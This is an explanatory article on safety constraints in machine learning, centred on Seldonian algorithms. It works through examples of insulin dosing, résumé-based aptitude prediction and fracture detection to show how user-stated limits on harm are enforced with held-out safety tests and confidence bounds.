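# Safety constraints in machine learning: stated by the user or fixed in the algorithm

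## What it means to constrain a learning algorithm

A safety constraint in machine learning is a limit on some harmful effect of a trained model, such as the share of malignant tumors that a classifier misses or the time that a patient spends with dangerously low blood sugar. A learning algorithm under such a constraint must keep the model within the limit while optimizing its main objective, such as accuracy. With a Seldonian algorithm, the user specifies what counts as harm and how much of it is acceptable. The algorithm then guarantees, with a probability the user also chooses, that it will not return a model that breaks the limit. With a fixed-definition algorithm, the designers define safety in advance, for example as "never do worse than the policy now in use" or "never enter these states", and users can at most set a few parameters.

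### Data, solutions and policies

A learning algorithm takes a data set and returns a solution, which may be a classifier, a regression line or a rule for acting. It looks for the solution that scores highest on an objective, a numerical measure of how well the solution performs. For a regression line, the objective is usually the average squared error with its sign reversed. This average covers every case the line might be applied to, but the algorithm has only the cases in its data, so it can only estimate the average.

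The solution a learning algorithm returns depends partly on which data happened to be collected. If a hospital had enrolled its patients a month later, it would have collected different records, and the same algorithm would have returned a somewhat different solution. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) therefore treats the data set D as a random variable and the algorithm as a function a, so the returned solution, a(D), is also random. The probability in a Seldonian guarantee describes what would happen over many data sets from the same source.

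Their medical example is a dosing rule for type 1 diabetes. People with this condition produce too little insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, and many inject it before meals. An overdose causes hypoglycemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. Too small a dose leaves blood sugar too high. A bolus calculator, the software that recommends the dose before a meal, can use this formula:

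dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

Someone has to tune the correction factor CF and the carbohydrate ratio CR for each patient. Suppose the target blood glucose is 108 mg/dL, the patient's reading is 158 and the meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate. With CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the formula gives 4 + 6 = 10 units of insulin. With CF = 10 and CR = 8.5, it gives about 12. For the simulated adult whom Thomas and colleagues studied, the first settings were close to the best available, and the second caused frequent hypoglycemia.

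Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A solution like this dosing rule is called a policy, and it gives the probability of each action in each situation. Actions earn rewards, and a policy's return is the total reward it collects. In the insulin study, the reward for each minute was a penalty that grew with the squared distance of blood glucose from 108 mg/dL, and a reading below the target was penalized twice as much as one equally far above it. The return for a day was the average over its minutes. Because meals vary in size and timing, the same settings produce very different returns from one day to the next, and a small set of records may not show which of two settings is better.

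The baseline policy is the one already in use, in this case a range of settings that a physician proposed at the start. The algorithm learns from data collected under this policy, and the patient can stay on it if the algorithm finds no policy that it can show to be acceptable.

A new policy can have a higher return and still be unsafe. In the insulin study, the return added penalties for high blood sugar to penalties for low blood sugar, so a policy could raise it by ending long spells of high blood sugar even if it caused some extra low blood sugar. A constraint limits low blood sugar separately, so a reduction in high blood sugar can't compensate for an increase in low blood sugar. The constraint function g measures undesirable behavior, and a solution is acceptable when g is zero or less. In this study, g was the average amount of low blood sugar under the new policy minus the average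 under the baseline policy.

### Four choices inside the word "safe"

Anyone who calls a model safe has chosen, knowingly or not, a definition of harm, a threshold, a failure probability, and a method of enforcement. People can agree on one of these choices and disagree on the rest.

Even a clinical term like "hypoglycemia" leaves the definition of harm open. Thomas and colleagues ran their experiments with a measure that weights low readings by severity, and again with one that counts only the time below 70 mg/dL. Ten minutes at 45 mg/dL is much worse than ten minutes at 65 mg/dL by the first measure, but the same by the second.

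The threshold is the largest amount of the harm that the user accepts. Diabetes specialists have published such thresholds. According to *Time in range*, an international consensus in 2019 recommended that people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes spend less than 4% of their time (a little under an hour a day) with glucose below 70 mg/dL, and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL. For frail patients, it recommended less than 1% below 70 mg/dL, a limit four times as strict for the same harm. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) represents the harm with a cost function c and the threshold with a separate number ξ.

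The failure probability, δ, is the largest accepted probability, over random training data, that the algorithm returns a solution with g above zero. The definition allows for failure because a random data set can be unrepresentative.

Enforcement is whatever the algorithm does to make the limit hold. The algorithm may subtract a penalty for harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the objective. This is a soft constraint, so the algorithm can accept more harm in exchange for better performance. The algorithm may also test a finished candidate on held-out data, or check each action while the system runs.

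The table shows who supplies each part in three designs. Safe policy improvement replaces the current policy only when the data give strong evidence that the new one earns an adequate return. A shield is a program that stops unsafe actions while a system learns and works.

| Design | Definition of harm | Threshold | Failure probability | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldonian algorithm | User, within a class that the designer allows | User | User | Designer: safety test on held-out data |
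| Safe policy improvement | Designer: too low a return | User, or data if the floor is the current policy's estimated return | User | Designer: safety test on held-out data |
| Shield | User, as a rule about what must never happen | Designer: no violations at all | Designer: zero, if the model of the environment is sound | Designer: removal or correction of unsafe actions |

The row for safe policy improvement follows *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), which lets users choose a minimum return and δ but not define harm as anything other than a low return. The row for the shield follows *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), which lets users define harm by writing a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. For example, a rule might say that the water in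 a tank never falls below one liter. Someone must also provide a simplified model of the environment. Because the designer has fixed the form of the rule, users can only forbid an event entirely and cannot ask for less of it on average.

Seldonian algorithms have a fixed part too, namely the guarantee. Before any user arrives, the designer has to make sure that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

holds for every g that the interface accepts. In words, the probability that the algorithm returns an unacceptable solution is at most δ. This is a condition on the algorithm and not on any single solution, so the user does not need to know which solutions are harmful. If the algorithm cannot show that its candidate is acceptable, it returns the answer No Solution Found. Where the proof rests on an approximation, such as the assumption that averages follow a normal distribution, Thomas and colleagues call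 the algorithm quasi-Seldonian. Their insulin algorithm is one of these.

The designer also decides which constraints the interface accepts. In one interface that UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* describes, the user chooses both the measure of harm and the threshold by typing an expression such as |FN[male] − FN[female]| ≤ 0.1, which limits the gap between the false-negative rates for men and women to ten percentage points. In the insulin algorithm, the user chooses only the measure of harm. The threshold is always the level under the baseline policy, so the user cannot use a g of that form to require that hypoglycemia be cut by half.

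Many designs fall between letting the user state the constraint and fixing it in the algorithm. Thomas and colleagues count earlier methods that raise the return with high confidence as Seldonian or quasi-Seldonian algorithms restricted to one definition of undesirable behavior. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a tolerance for a chosen kind of loss, but it also requires a policy that is already safe and limits how far a new policy may depart from it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), the algorithm learns both the cost function and the threshold from people's preferences, so neither the user nor the designer writes the constraint.

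### Two levels of probability

A Seldonian guarantee often contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is part of the definition of g. For a classifier that labels tumors benign or malignant, Thomas and colleagues suggest a g that is zero or less exactly when the probability of labeling a malignant tumor benign (a false negative) is at most 0.1%. If that probability is taken over malignant tumors only, an acceptable model misses at most 1 in 1,000 of them on average. This limit applies to the trained model, which either meets it or does not.

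The other probability, δ, is the maximum chance that training produces an unacceptable model. If δ is 5% and 100 hospitals each collect their own data set from the same population and run the algorithm once, at most about 5 of them should receive a model that misses more than 0.1%. The rest receive an acceptable model or No Solution Found. A real hospital has only one data set and one model, and it cannot tell from the guarantee whether that model is acceptable. δ also does not limit how bad an unacceptable model is, so its miss rate might be 0.11% or 10%.

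The 5 in 100 refers to all training runs, including those that return no model. If 80 of 100 runs end in No Solution Found and 5 return an unacceptable model, the guarantee holds, but a quarter of the 20 models that hospitals receive break the limit.

Repeated runs also increase the risk. If a clinic runs the algorithm k times on growing data, the probability that at least one run returns an unacceptable solution can be as high as kδ, capped at 1. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the 2015 paper, which printed this bound as 2δ. With δ at 5% and a new run every month, the bound for a year is 60%.

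Other papers use δ differently. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it can be the probability that a system leaves a set of safe states at some point during use. This is a property of the running policy, so in Seldonian terms it belongs inside g. The survey of constraint formulations includes a stricter version, in which the cost must stay below the threshold at every step with probability 1.

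Prinster and colleagues guarantee that the expected loss, averaged over both the data and later use, stays at or below the user's tolerance. They point out that neither their guarantee nor the Seldonian one is always stronger. Suppose the harm limit is 5%. If nine data sets in ten lead to a policy with 4% harm and the tenth leads to one with 14%, the average is 5%, but a tenth of the runs exceed the limit, which a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 5% would not allow. If instead 95 runs in 100 lead to 5% harm and the other 5 lead to certain harm, the Seldonian condition holds, but the average is 9.75%. A user who fears a single disastrous model would want a different guarantee from a user who cares about total harm over many deployments.

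### Origin and name

The Seldonian framework grew out of work on online advertising, where a bad policy loses clicks and customers. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, February 2015) showed how to compute a lower confidence bound on the return of a new policy from data that other policies had produced, without running the new policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by the same three researchers, used the bound in an algorithm that proposes a policy only if it passes a test. This algorithm already had much of what later Seldonian algorithms use, including δ, the held-out data and the answer No Solution Found. The three researchers also distinguished "safe" algorithms from "semi-safe" ones that rely on a false but reasonable assumption, a distinction that later became Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian.

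The general framework appeared in a 2017 preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues. They replaced the single requirement about return with any g that the user can specify through the interface, and extended the idea from reinforcement learning to regression. They described the designer's task as a search over algorithms, which they called a Seldonian optimization problem. *Science* received the work in November 2016 and published it in November 2019, with a classification algorithm added. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the framework to language models, with the expected harmfulness of a model's responses as g.

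The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, one of which forbids them to harm a human being. To explain the choice of name, Thomas said in UMass Amherst's *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees* that the laws require certainty, but robots can never be certain that no one will come to harm, so they are "paralyzed with indecision". Seldon's solution is to reason about safety using probabilities.

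## The case for letting the user state the constraint

A doctor can recognize dangerously low blood sugar, and a hiring manager can say what would make a screening tool unfair, but neither is likely to know which settings of a trained model would cause the harm. Thomas and colleagues argue that standard machine learning requires this knowledge because it gives users no direct way to limit what a trained model does. They propose that the user state the constraint and the algorithm's designer handle the statistics. Their proposal does not give machines moral values or protect against harms that the user never thought of.

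### Searching over algorithms

The standard formulation describes the solution that an algorithm should find:

θ* ∈ arg max f(θ), over all θ in Θ

The feasible set Θ contains every solution that the algorithm may return, and the objective f scores those solutions. A user who wants to prevent some harm can change only Θ or f. The user must therefore know either which solutions are harmful, to remove them from Θ, or how much to lower their scores under f.

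Thomas and colleagues write down the designer's goal instead, which they call a Seldonian optimization problem:

arg max f(a), over all algorithms a that the designer considers,
subject to Pr(g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_i for each i from 1 to n

Here f rates a whole algorithm, for example by the average accuracy of the models it returns. Each of the n constraints has its own measure of harm g_i and its own failure probability δ_i.

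The search is over algorithms because the requirement is a probability, and nothing about a fixed solution is random. A particular regression line either breaks the limit or does not, so the probability that it is acceptable is 0 or 1. Requiring that probability to be at least 95% therefore means requiring the line to be acceptable, which nobody can check without knowing the population behind the data. An algorithm can fail on some data sets and not on others, and a designer can prove a limit on how often it fails without knowing the population, since some statistical bounds hold for almost any distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* lists this as a strength of the framework.

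The designer has to supply this proof, which makes the job harder than in standard machine learning, as Thomas and colleagues admit. But the designer does this work once, and it spares users the analysis that the standard formulation requires each of them to repeat for every new problem. Prinster and colleagues point out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else's algorithm has already trained.

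The constraints in the formula hold separately, so with two constraints at δ = 5%, the probability of returning a solution that breaks at least one of them can reach 10%. A user who wants 5% overall can combine them into a single g that is zero or less only when both limits hold. No Solution Found also counts as acceptable by definition, so an algorithm that always returned it would satisfy every constraint. The designer therefore needs an f that gives such an algorithm a low rating.

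### Three design steps

Thomas and colleagues divide the designer's work into three steps:

1. Define the goal. The designer writes a Seldonian optimization problem, choosing f and deciding what the data will contain.
2. Define the interface. The designer decides which functions g the algorithm will accept and how a user will specify one.
3. Create the algorithm. Finding the best possible algorithm is usually intractable, so the framework requires only that the algorithm satisfy the constraints while it tries to increase f.

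The interface determines whether the user's job really is easier. UMass advises designers in its tutorial not to ask users for code that computes g, or for a list of acceptable solutions, because users typically have neither. An easier request is to label outcomes. A patient or doctor could mark each day in the records as containing hypoglycemia or not, and UMass' *Advanced Topics* shows how such labels become a constraint:

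g(θ) = Pr(U | θ) − Pr(U | θ_cur)

U is the marked outcome and θ_cur is the solution now in use, so the threshold is again the baseline's level. Replacing the second term with a fixed number, such as 0.02, limits the frequency of U to 2%. Labeling works best in reinforcement learning, where the user only has to judge what happened. In classification, the user may have to judge every prediction the model could make for each case. In regression there are infinitely many possible predictions, so the user has to supply a rule to label them.

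Some harms are easier than others to express as a formula, such as a limit on false-negative rates. *Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, describes a graphical interface in which users build such formulas from ready-made blocks. In its example, a model that approves loans must accept men and women at rates within 15 percentage points of each other. The paper also mentions a chess-playing robot that broke a child's finger, a harm that is easy to recognize but hard to define mathematically.

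With either interface, the user has to choose the definition of safety or fairness. Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* explains that this choice is left open because the appropriate definition can differ between predicting crime, approving loans and dosing insulin.

### A regression that treats two groups differently

Thomas and colleagues use linear regression, one of the simplest methods in data analysis, to show how hard it can be to prevent harm without such an interface. An employer wants to predict job applicants' aptitude from a score for the quality of their résumés. Applicants belong to two groups of equal size, A and B. Aptitude is normally distributed in each group with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. The résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise, which also has a standard deviation of 1. The employer has records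 of 1,000 past applicants but does not know any of these facts about the population.

Because applicants in group A really do have higher aptitudes on average, Thomas and colleagues do not treat higher predictions for them as discrimination. They look at errors instead:

d = (mean of prediction − aptitude in A) − (mean of prediction − aptitude in B)

A negative d means that the predictions underrate group A relative to group B.

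Least squares regression picks the line with the smallest average squared error. With unlimited data, that line is y = (2/3)x. The average résumé score in group A is 1, so the average prediction is 0.67, which is 0.33 below the true average. In group B the average score is −1 and the average prediction is −0.67, which is 0.33 too high. The gap d is therefore −0.67, a large value when most aptitudes lie between −3 and 3. The average gap over 10,000 simulated training sets of 1,000 applicants each was also −0.67.

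The gap comes from the objective. A high score is partly luck, so the line reduces its squared error by pulling every prediction toward the overall average of 0. That average lies below the mean of group A and above the mean of group B, so the pull lowers predictions for A and raises them for B. For a line through the origin with slope s, a short calculation gives

d = 2(s − 1) and average squared error = 3s² − 4s + 2

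A slope of 1 closes the gap but raises the squared error from 0.67 to 1, so minimizing squared error alone would not produce it.

Better data would not solve the employer's problem. The groups are already the same size, the recorded aptitudes are accurate, and future applicants come from the same population as past ones. More data would not help either, because the gap is −0.67 even with unlimited data. Hiding group membership would change nothing, since the line was fitted without it. Thomas and colleagues also rule out the choice of a straight line as the cause, arguing that (2/3)x is the best of all possible predictors. It is only the best straight line, but their conclusion holds because the best curve still leaves a gap of about −0.65.

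Using group membership openly works in this example. With enough data, fitting a separate line to each group gives an average error of zero in both. But résumés often do not state the group, and the lines can be inaccurate when samples are small. In another simulated population, with records of five people per group, separate lines produced an average gap of 0.42. The method also fails if the employer considers some errors worse than others of the same size, for instance if underrating an applicant matters more than overrating one.

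A statistician could work all of this out, but the argument is that a hiring manager should not have to, and that even a statistician would need to analyze the data before knowing which remedy fits. The problem also occurs in real populations, not just invented ones. Three standard methods, applied to the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, overestimated the university grades of men and underestimated those of women.

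### Four other ways to impose a limit

Suppose the employer limits the gap to 0.1 in either direction. With a Seldonian algorithm, the employer enters g(θ) = |d(θ)| − 0.1 and a value for δ. With older methods, the employer could express the same limit in several other ways, but Thomas and colleagues object to each.

A hard constraint removes unacceptable solutions from Θ before the search begins. In this population, the acceptable lines are those with a slope between 0.95 and 1.05. If the group means were 0.5 and −0.5 instead, the range would be 0.9 to 1.1. The employer does not know the means, so they cannot write down the set of acceptable lines. Hard constraints can work when someone already knows a system well enough to say what to exclude, as engineers do when designing controllers that keep a machine out of particular states.

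With a soft constraint, the algorithm minimizes squared error + λ|d|. In the simulations of Thomas and colleagues, λ had to be about 4.9 to bring the average gap down to 0.1. They found this value by trying many weights on 1,000 training sets each and measuring the results against the true population. An employer has one training set and cannot see the population. Thomas and colleagues also considered an employer who is wrong by a factor of two. At λ = 2.45 the gap is well above 0.1, and at λ = 9.8 the predictions are less accurate than they need to be. (Minimizing the penalized error as they print it, with unlimited data, gives λ = 0.85 and not 4.9, so their simulation may have scaled the penalty differently. Either way, the number 0.1 does not tell the employer what λ should be.)

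The difference is partly one of units. The employer's limit of 0.1 is on the same scale as aptitude, so its meaning is clear before anyone looks at the data. λ sets how much squared error to accept for a given reduction in the gap, and its effect depends on how much each reduction lowers accuracy. Multiobjective methods compute the whole range of best compromises between accuracy and the gap, but the employer still has to pick one, which amounts to picking λ.

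A suitable λ exists in the résumé example, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example where none does. The task is to minimize cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where cos(x) is 0.87. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimizing cos(x) + λ sin(x) instead. For any λ below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1, twice the limit. For any λ above 1, it is at x = 0, which respects the limit but raises cos(x) to 1. At λ = 1 the two end points tie, so no λ gives π/6. The same thing can happen whenever the curve of best trade-offs is not convex, which is possible in deep learning and hard to detect in advance.

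Even where a good λ exists, finding it can require repeated training. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an experiment whose goal was to set half of a neural network's parameters to zero, and they needed seven full training runs to find a suitable penalty. They also object that penalties weaken accountability. Changing a fairness limit from 0.1 to 0.2 visibly relaxes a requirement, while lowering λ may relax it just as much but look like routine tuning. This favors explicit thresholds whether or not a Seldonian algorithm enforces them.

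Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences that people are willing to trade off, and Thomas and colleagues agree. In diabetes treatment, they would put a strict constraint on low blood sugar but let the algorithm balance good glucose control against the smaller harm of injecting more insulin.

Chance constraints, which Charnes and Cooper introduced in 1959, bring in probability:

Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

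W stands for the circumstances that a solution will meet, such as a robot's surroundings. The formula resembles the Seldonian one, but a chance constraint treats the solution θ as fixed and W as uncertain, whereas in a Seldonian constraint the solution itself varies because it depends on random data. Most methods for chance constraints require the user to know the distribution of W, and the employer does not know the distribution of applicants. Some variants need only a set of possible distributions or samples, but they usually assume that the problem has a convenient mathematical form. Thomas and colleagues knew of none that could handle the résumé example.

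Robust optimization looks for a solution that works reasonably well in every environment the user considers possible. To use it, the employer would have to describe a set of populations that is small enough to be useful but still contains the real one. Risk-sensitive methods require less knowledge, because they penalize solutions whose results vary widely or judge a solution by its worst outcomes. But the designer then decides what counts as bad, and a line can give very consistent predictions that are too low for one group. Standard risk-sensitive methods also lack practical guarantees about the solutions they return.

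### Why checking each solution separately is not enough

A more tempting alternative is to keep the user's g and have the algorithm compute, from the data, a confidence that each solution is acceptable. It would discard every solution with a confidence below 1 − δ and return the best of the rest. Each remaining solution would then have passed a test at the level the user chose.

Thomas and colleagues show that this design can fail far more often than δ. If each harmful solution has a probability of up to δ of passing by luck, the probability that the algorithm returns a harmful one can be as large as

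min(1, δ|Θ|)

where |Θ| is the number of solutions in the feasible set. Suppose there are 20 solutions, all harmful, and δ = 0.05. In the worst case, a different one passes on each data set and no two ever pass together. Some harmful solution then passes every time, and the algorithm returns it with probability 20 × 0.05 = 1. If the 20 tests are independent, the probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Adding acceptable solutions need not help, because a harmful one that passes by luck may score higher on the objective.

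The set of all straight lines is infinite, so the formula gives no protection in the résumé example. A Seldonian constraint avoids this problem by applying only to the solution the algorithm returns. The algorithm usually satisfies the constraint by choosing a single candidate with part of the data and testing it with the rest.

### The reply that λ can tune itself

Some objections to soft constraints assume that a person picks λ and keeps it fixed. An algorithm can adjust λ during training, raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it while the model is below it. The user then states a threshold in ordinary units, much as with a Seldonian algorithm.

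Adjusting the constraint's weight, λ, automatically answers much of the complaint about tuning. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target, though they note that a finer search might have found one that did. With automatic tuning, they still had to choose how fast λ changes, but 15 of the 20 speeds they tried met the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target.

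Automatic tuning does not guarantee that the constraints will hold on new data. The algorithm adjusts λ according to the training data, and a small training set may show no gap between two groups when the population has a large one. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy its constraints in training and violate them in use, though they add that fixed penalties are no better at preventing this. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) reduced the problem by fitting the model on one data set and enforcing the constraints on another.

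Training may also fail to meet the limit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that λ can oscillate and that a policy violates its constraints when λ reacts too slowly. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) calls such methods "severely limited" at recovering solutions that satisfy the constraints, but proves that they come close when the model is flexible enough.

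Some guarantees hold with high probability but allow some violation of the constraint. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) guarantees solutions that approximately satisfy the constraints. *AL-CoLe* (2025) proves that, for a single constraint, the violation is at most ζ(N, δ) with probability 1 − 3δ, where ζ is a margin that depends on the number of samples N. If the limit on the gap is 0.1 and ζ is 0.03, the guarantee covers gaps up to 0.13. A user could compensate by setting the limit to 0.07. But the proof also assumes that training finds an exact optimum, and Ramirez and colleagues note that methods for training neural networks are not guaranteed to do so. A test on separate data does not need this assumption, because it bounds the harm of the finished model regardless of how it was trained.

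Thomas and colleagues anticipated automatic tuning. They wrote that an algorithm should ideally choose λ from the data and combine this with statistical bounds that hold for finite samples, and that such an algorithm would be an instance of their proposal. Automatic tuning can therefore find a good candidate in a Seldonian algorithm, provided that a separate step decides whether to return it to the user.

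## How a Seldonian algorithm enforces a stated constraint

Most Seldonian algorithms use one part of the data to search for a candidate and the rest to test it. The guarantee comes from the test alone, so designers can use almost any method for the search.

### Search with one part of the data, test with the rest

The regression algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2019 has four steps:

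1. Split the data into selection data (20%) and held-out data (80%).
2. Candidate selection: use the selection data to pick one solution, the candidate, that should perform well and pass the test.
3. Safety test: use the held-out data to compute an upper bound U, a number that is at least as large as the candidate's g with probability 1 − δ or more.
4. Return the candidate if U is zero or less. Otherwise return No Solution Found.

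Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds fractures in X-rays and misses at most 10% of them, with δ = 0.05. The constraint function is g = miss rate − 0.10. The hospital has 625 X-rays that show a fracture, so 125 go to selection and 500 to the safety test. The candidate misses 35 of the 500, or 7%. This is below the limit, but another 500 X-rays would have given a different number, so the safety test has to allow for the possibility that the candidate's miss rate over all future patients is above 10%.

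The 20/80 split is a design choice. More selection data helps the algorithm find a better candidate, and more held-out data tightens the upper bound. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial C* uses 400 of 1,000 data points for selection.

### An upper bound from 500 cases

Each held-out X-ray gives one measurement, which is 1 if the candidate misses the fracture and 0 if it finds it. The average of these measurements is the observed miss rate, 0.07. An upper bound adds a margin in case the sample understates the true miss rate, and Thomas and colleagues compute this bound in two ways.

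Hoeffding's inequality gives

upper bound = average + b √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

where m is the number of measurements and b is the width of the range they can fall in, here 1. With m = 500 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.055 and the upper bound on the miss rate is about 12.5%. That is above 10%, so the algorithm returns No Solution Found.

Student's t-test gives

upper bound = average + t · s / √m

where s is the standard deviation of the measurements and t comes from a standard table (it depends on δ and m, and is 1.648 here). The value of s is 0.255, so the margin is 0.019 and the upper bound is about 8.9%. With this bound the algorithm returns the same candidate.

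Hoeffding's margin is larger because it has to be valid for any distribution of measurements between 0 and 1, including one where half the cases are misses and the average varies most from sample to sample. It is no smaller when misses are rare, as they were in this sample. At an observed miss rate of 7%, bringing the upper bound down to 10% would take 1,665 held-out fractures with Hoeffding's inequality and about 200 with the t-test.

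Other options fall between these two. Thomas and colleagues suggest Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed spread, as the t-test does, but is valid for any measurements in a known range. When every measurement is 0 or 1, the binomial distribution gives an exact bound. For 35 misses in 500, this bound is the highest miss rate at which 35 or fewer misses would still have a 5% chance.

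| Bound | What it assumes about the measurements, besides independence | Upper bound for 35 misses in 500 | Result | Cases needed at a 7% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Known range | 12.5% | No Solution Found | 1,665 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Known range | 11.8% | No Solution Found | about 1,030 |
| Exact binomial | Each is 0 or 1 | 9.2% | Candidate returned | about 300 |
| Student's t | Their average is normally distributed | 8.9% | Candidate returned | about 200 |

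### What a quasi-Seldonian algorithm gives up

An algorithm that uses the t-test is quasi-Seldonian because averages of real measurements are only approximately normal. The other three bounds in the table do not rely on this approximation, so an algorithm that uses any of them is Seldonian.

In the fracture example, the t-test's approximation raises the risk only slightly. The unacceptable candidate most likely to pass is one that misses just over 10% of fractures. With the t-test, it passes if it misses 39 or fewer of the 500, which has a probability of about 5.5%, slightly more than the 5% the hospital asked for. The exact bound allows up to 38 misses, which lowers the probability to about 4%. Hoeffding's inequality allows only 22, which lowers it to about three in a million and makes the test far stricter than the hospital's 5% limit requires.

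The t-test can fail badly when harm is rare. If the tumor classifier has a limit of 0.1% on missed malignant tumors and a candidate really misses 0.2%, there is a 37% chance that it misses none in a sample of 500 malignant tumors. Every measurement is then 0, so the average, the standard deviation and the upper bound are also 0, and the candidate passes, even though δ nominally limits the chance of this error to 5%. The exact bound would require at least 2,995 malignant tumors with no misses to accept any candidate, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about 1.5 million.

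Thomas and colleagues defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms because bounds that hold for every distribution can require more data than anyone has, and because scientists already rely on t-tests in high-risk medical research. They ask designers to state the false assumptions an algorithm makes, since users may not know them. They also object to calling a t-test algorithm Seldonian by saying it is only for problems where the averages are exactly normal, because almost no real problem meets that condition and people would still use the algorithm on the others.

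### Why the guarantee holds for any candidate

The proof that the algorithm meets the constraint takes only a few lines. Write U(θ) for the upper bound that the safety test computes for a solution θ. If someone picks θ without looking at the held-out data, the bound is wrong with probability at most δ:

Pr(g(θ) > U(θ)) ≤ δ

The algorithm fails only if it returns a candidate θ_c with g(θ_c) > 0, and it returns a candidate only if U(θ_c) ≤ 0. So whenever it fails, g(θ_c) > U(θ_c), which means the bound U(θ_c) was too low.

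Any particular set of selection data determines the candidate. The held-out data are independent of the selection data, so they are still an ordinary random sample. The inequality therefore applies to this candidate, and the probability of failure is at most δ. This bound holds for every set of selection data, so it also holds overall. No Solution Found counts as acceptable, so it adds nothing to the probability of failure.

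The proof does not depend on how the algorithm chose the candidate. The candidate could come from training a neural network, an expert's guess or even an attempt to find the most harmful model, and the probability of returning an unacceptable solution would still be at most δ. A bad search only makes the algorithm return No Solution Found more often.

The proof holds only if the candidate is independent of the held-out data. Suppose the hospital's algorithm instead searches and tests on the same 500 fractures, and the search covers 1,000 models that each miss 12% of all fractures but make unrelated errors. Each model has about a 0.15% chance of missing 39 or fewer of the 500 and so passing the t-test. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 passes is nearly 80%, and a search for models with few misses will find it. On fresh X-rays, that model's chance of passing would again be about 0.15%.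 A user who gets No Solution Found, adjusts the model and tests it again on the same held-out data creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

Splitting the data leaves less for both the search and the test. In online experiments, the effects of a change are often small compared with the noise, and splitting can leave too little data to detect them. *SNPL* (2025) is designed for this setting and uses the whole data set both to choose a policy and to test it. It relies on algorithmic stability, meaning that changing one record hardly affects which policy the algorithm chooses. The choice then depends only weakly on the particular sample, so a bound computed from the same sample needs only a limited correction.

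### Choosing a candidate that will pass

If candidate selection simply looked for the most accurate model, the candidate would often fail the safety test. Adding the constraint at its exact limit would not be enough either, because a model with an estimated miss rate of 9.9% has almost no chance of passing a test that adds a margin. Candidate selection therefore predicts the result of the test. In the t-test version, it computes

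predicted upper bound = average + 2 · t · s / √(size of the held-out data)

The average and s come from the selection data, but the formula uses the number of held-out cases because those cases will determine the real margin.

The factor of 2 makes the prediction deliberately pessimistic. Without it, the search in the fracture example could choose a candidate with a miss rate just under 8% in the selection data. If that were also its true miss rate, the candidate would pass the safety test only about half the time, because the 500 held-out X-rays are as likely to show a slightly higher rate as a slightly lower one. With the factor of 2, the candidate's miss rate in the selection data must be about 6.4% or less. A candidate with a true miss rate of 6.4% passes about 91% of the time.

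In practice the chance of passing is somewhat lower, because the search favors models that perform well on the selection data, and some of them do so by luck. The factor also excludes models with miss rates between 6.4% and 8% that might have been more accurate overall. The guarantee does not depend on the factor, because the safety test does not use it. The Seldonian Toolkit sets the factor to 2 by default (*seldonian.parse_tree.parse_tree.ParseTree*), and developers can set a different one for each bound.

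Thomas and colleagues turn the prediction into a score that an ordinary optimizer can minimize. If a regression line is predicted to pass the safety test, its score is its average squared error. Otherwise, its score is the largest possible squared error plus the amount by which the predicted upper bound exceeds the limit. Every line predicted to pass therefore scores lower than every line predicted to fail. Among the lines predicted to fail, the score falls as the bound gets closer to the limit, which guides the optimizer toward lines predicted to pass.

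A Seldonian algorithm tends to return solutions whose harm is only slightly below the limit, since reducing harm further usually reduces accuracy. A user who wants less harm than the limit allows can add a soft constraint, weighted by λ, to the score. Thomas and colleagues tested this in their regression algorithm. There, a badly chosen λ can make the predictions less accurate or the gap between groups wider than the user hoped, but it cannot raise the probability of returning an unacceptable line above the level the safety test allows.

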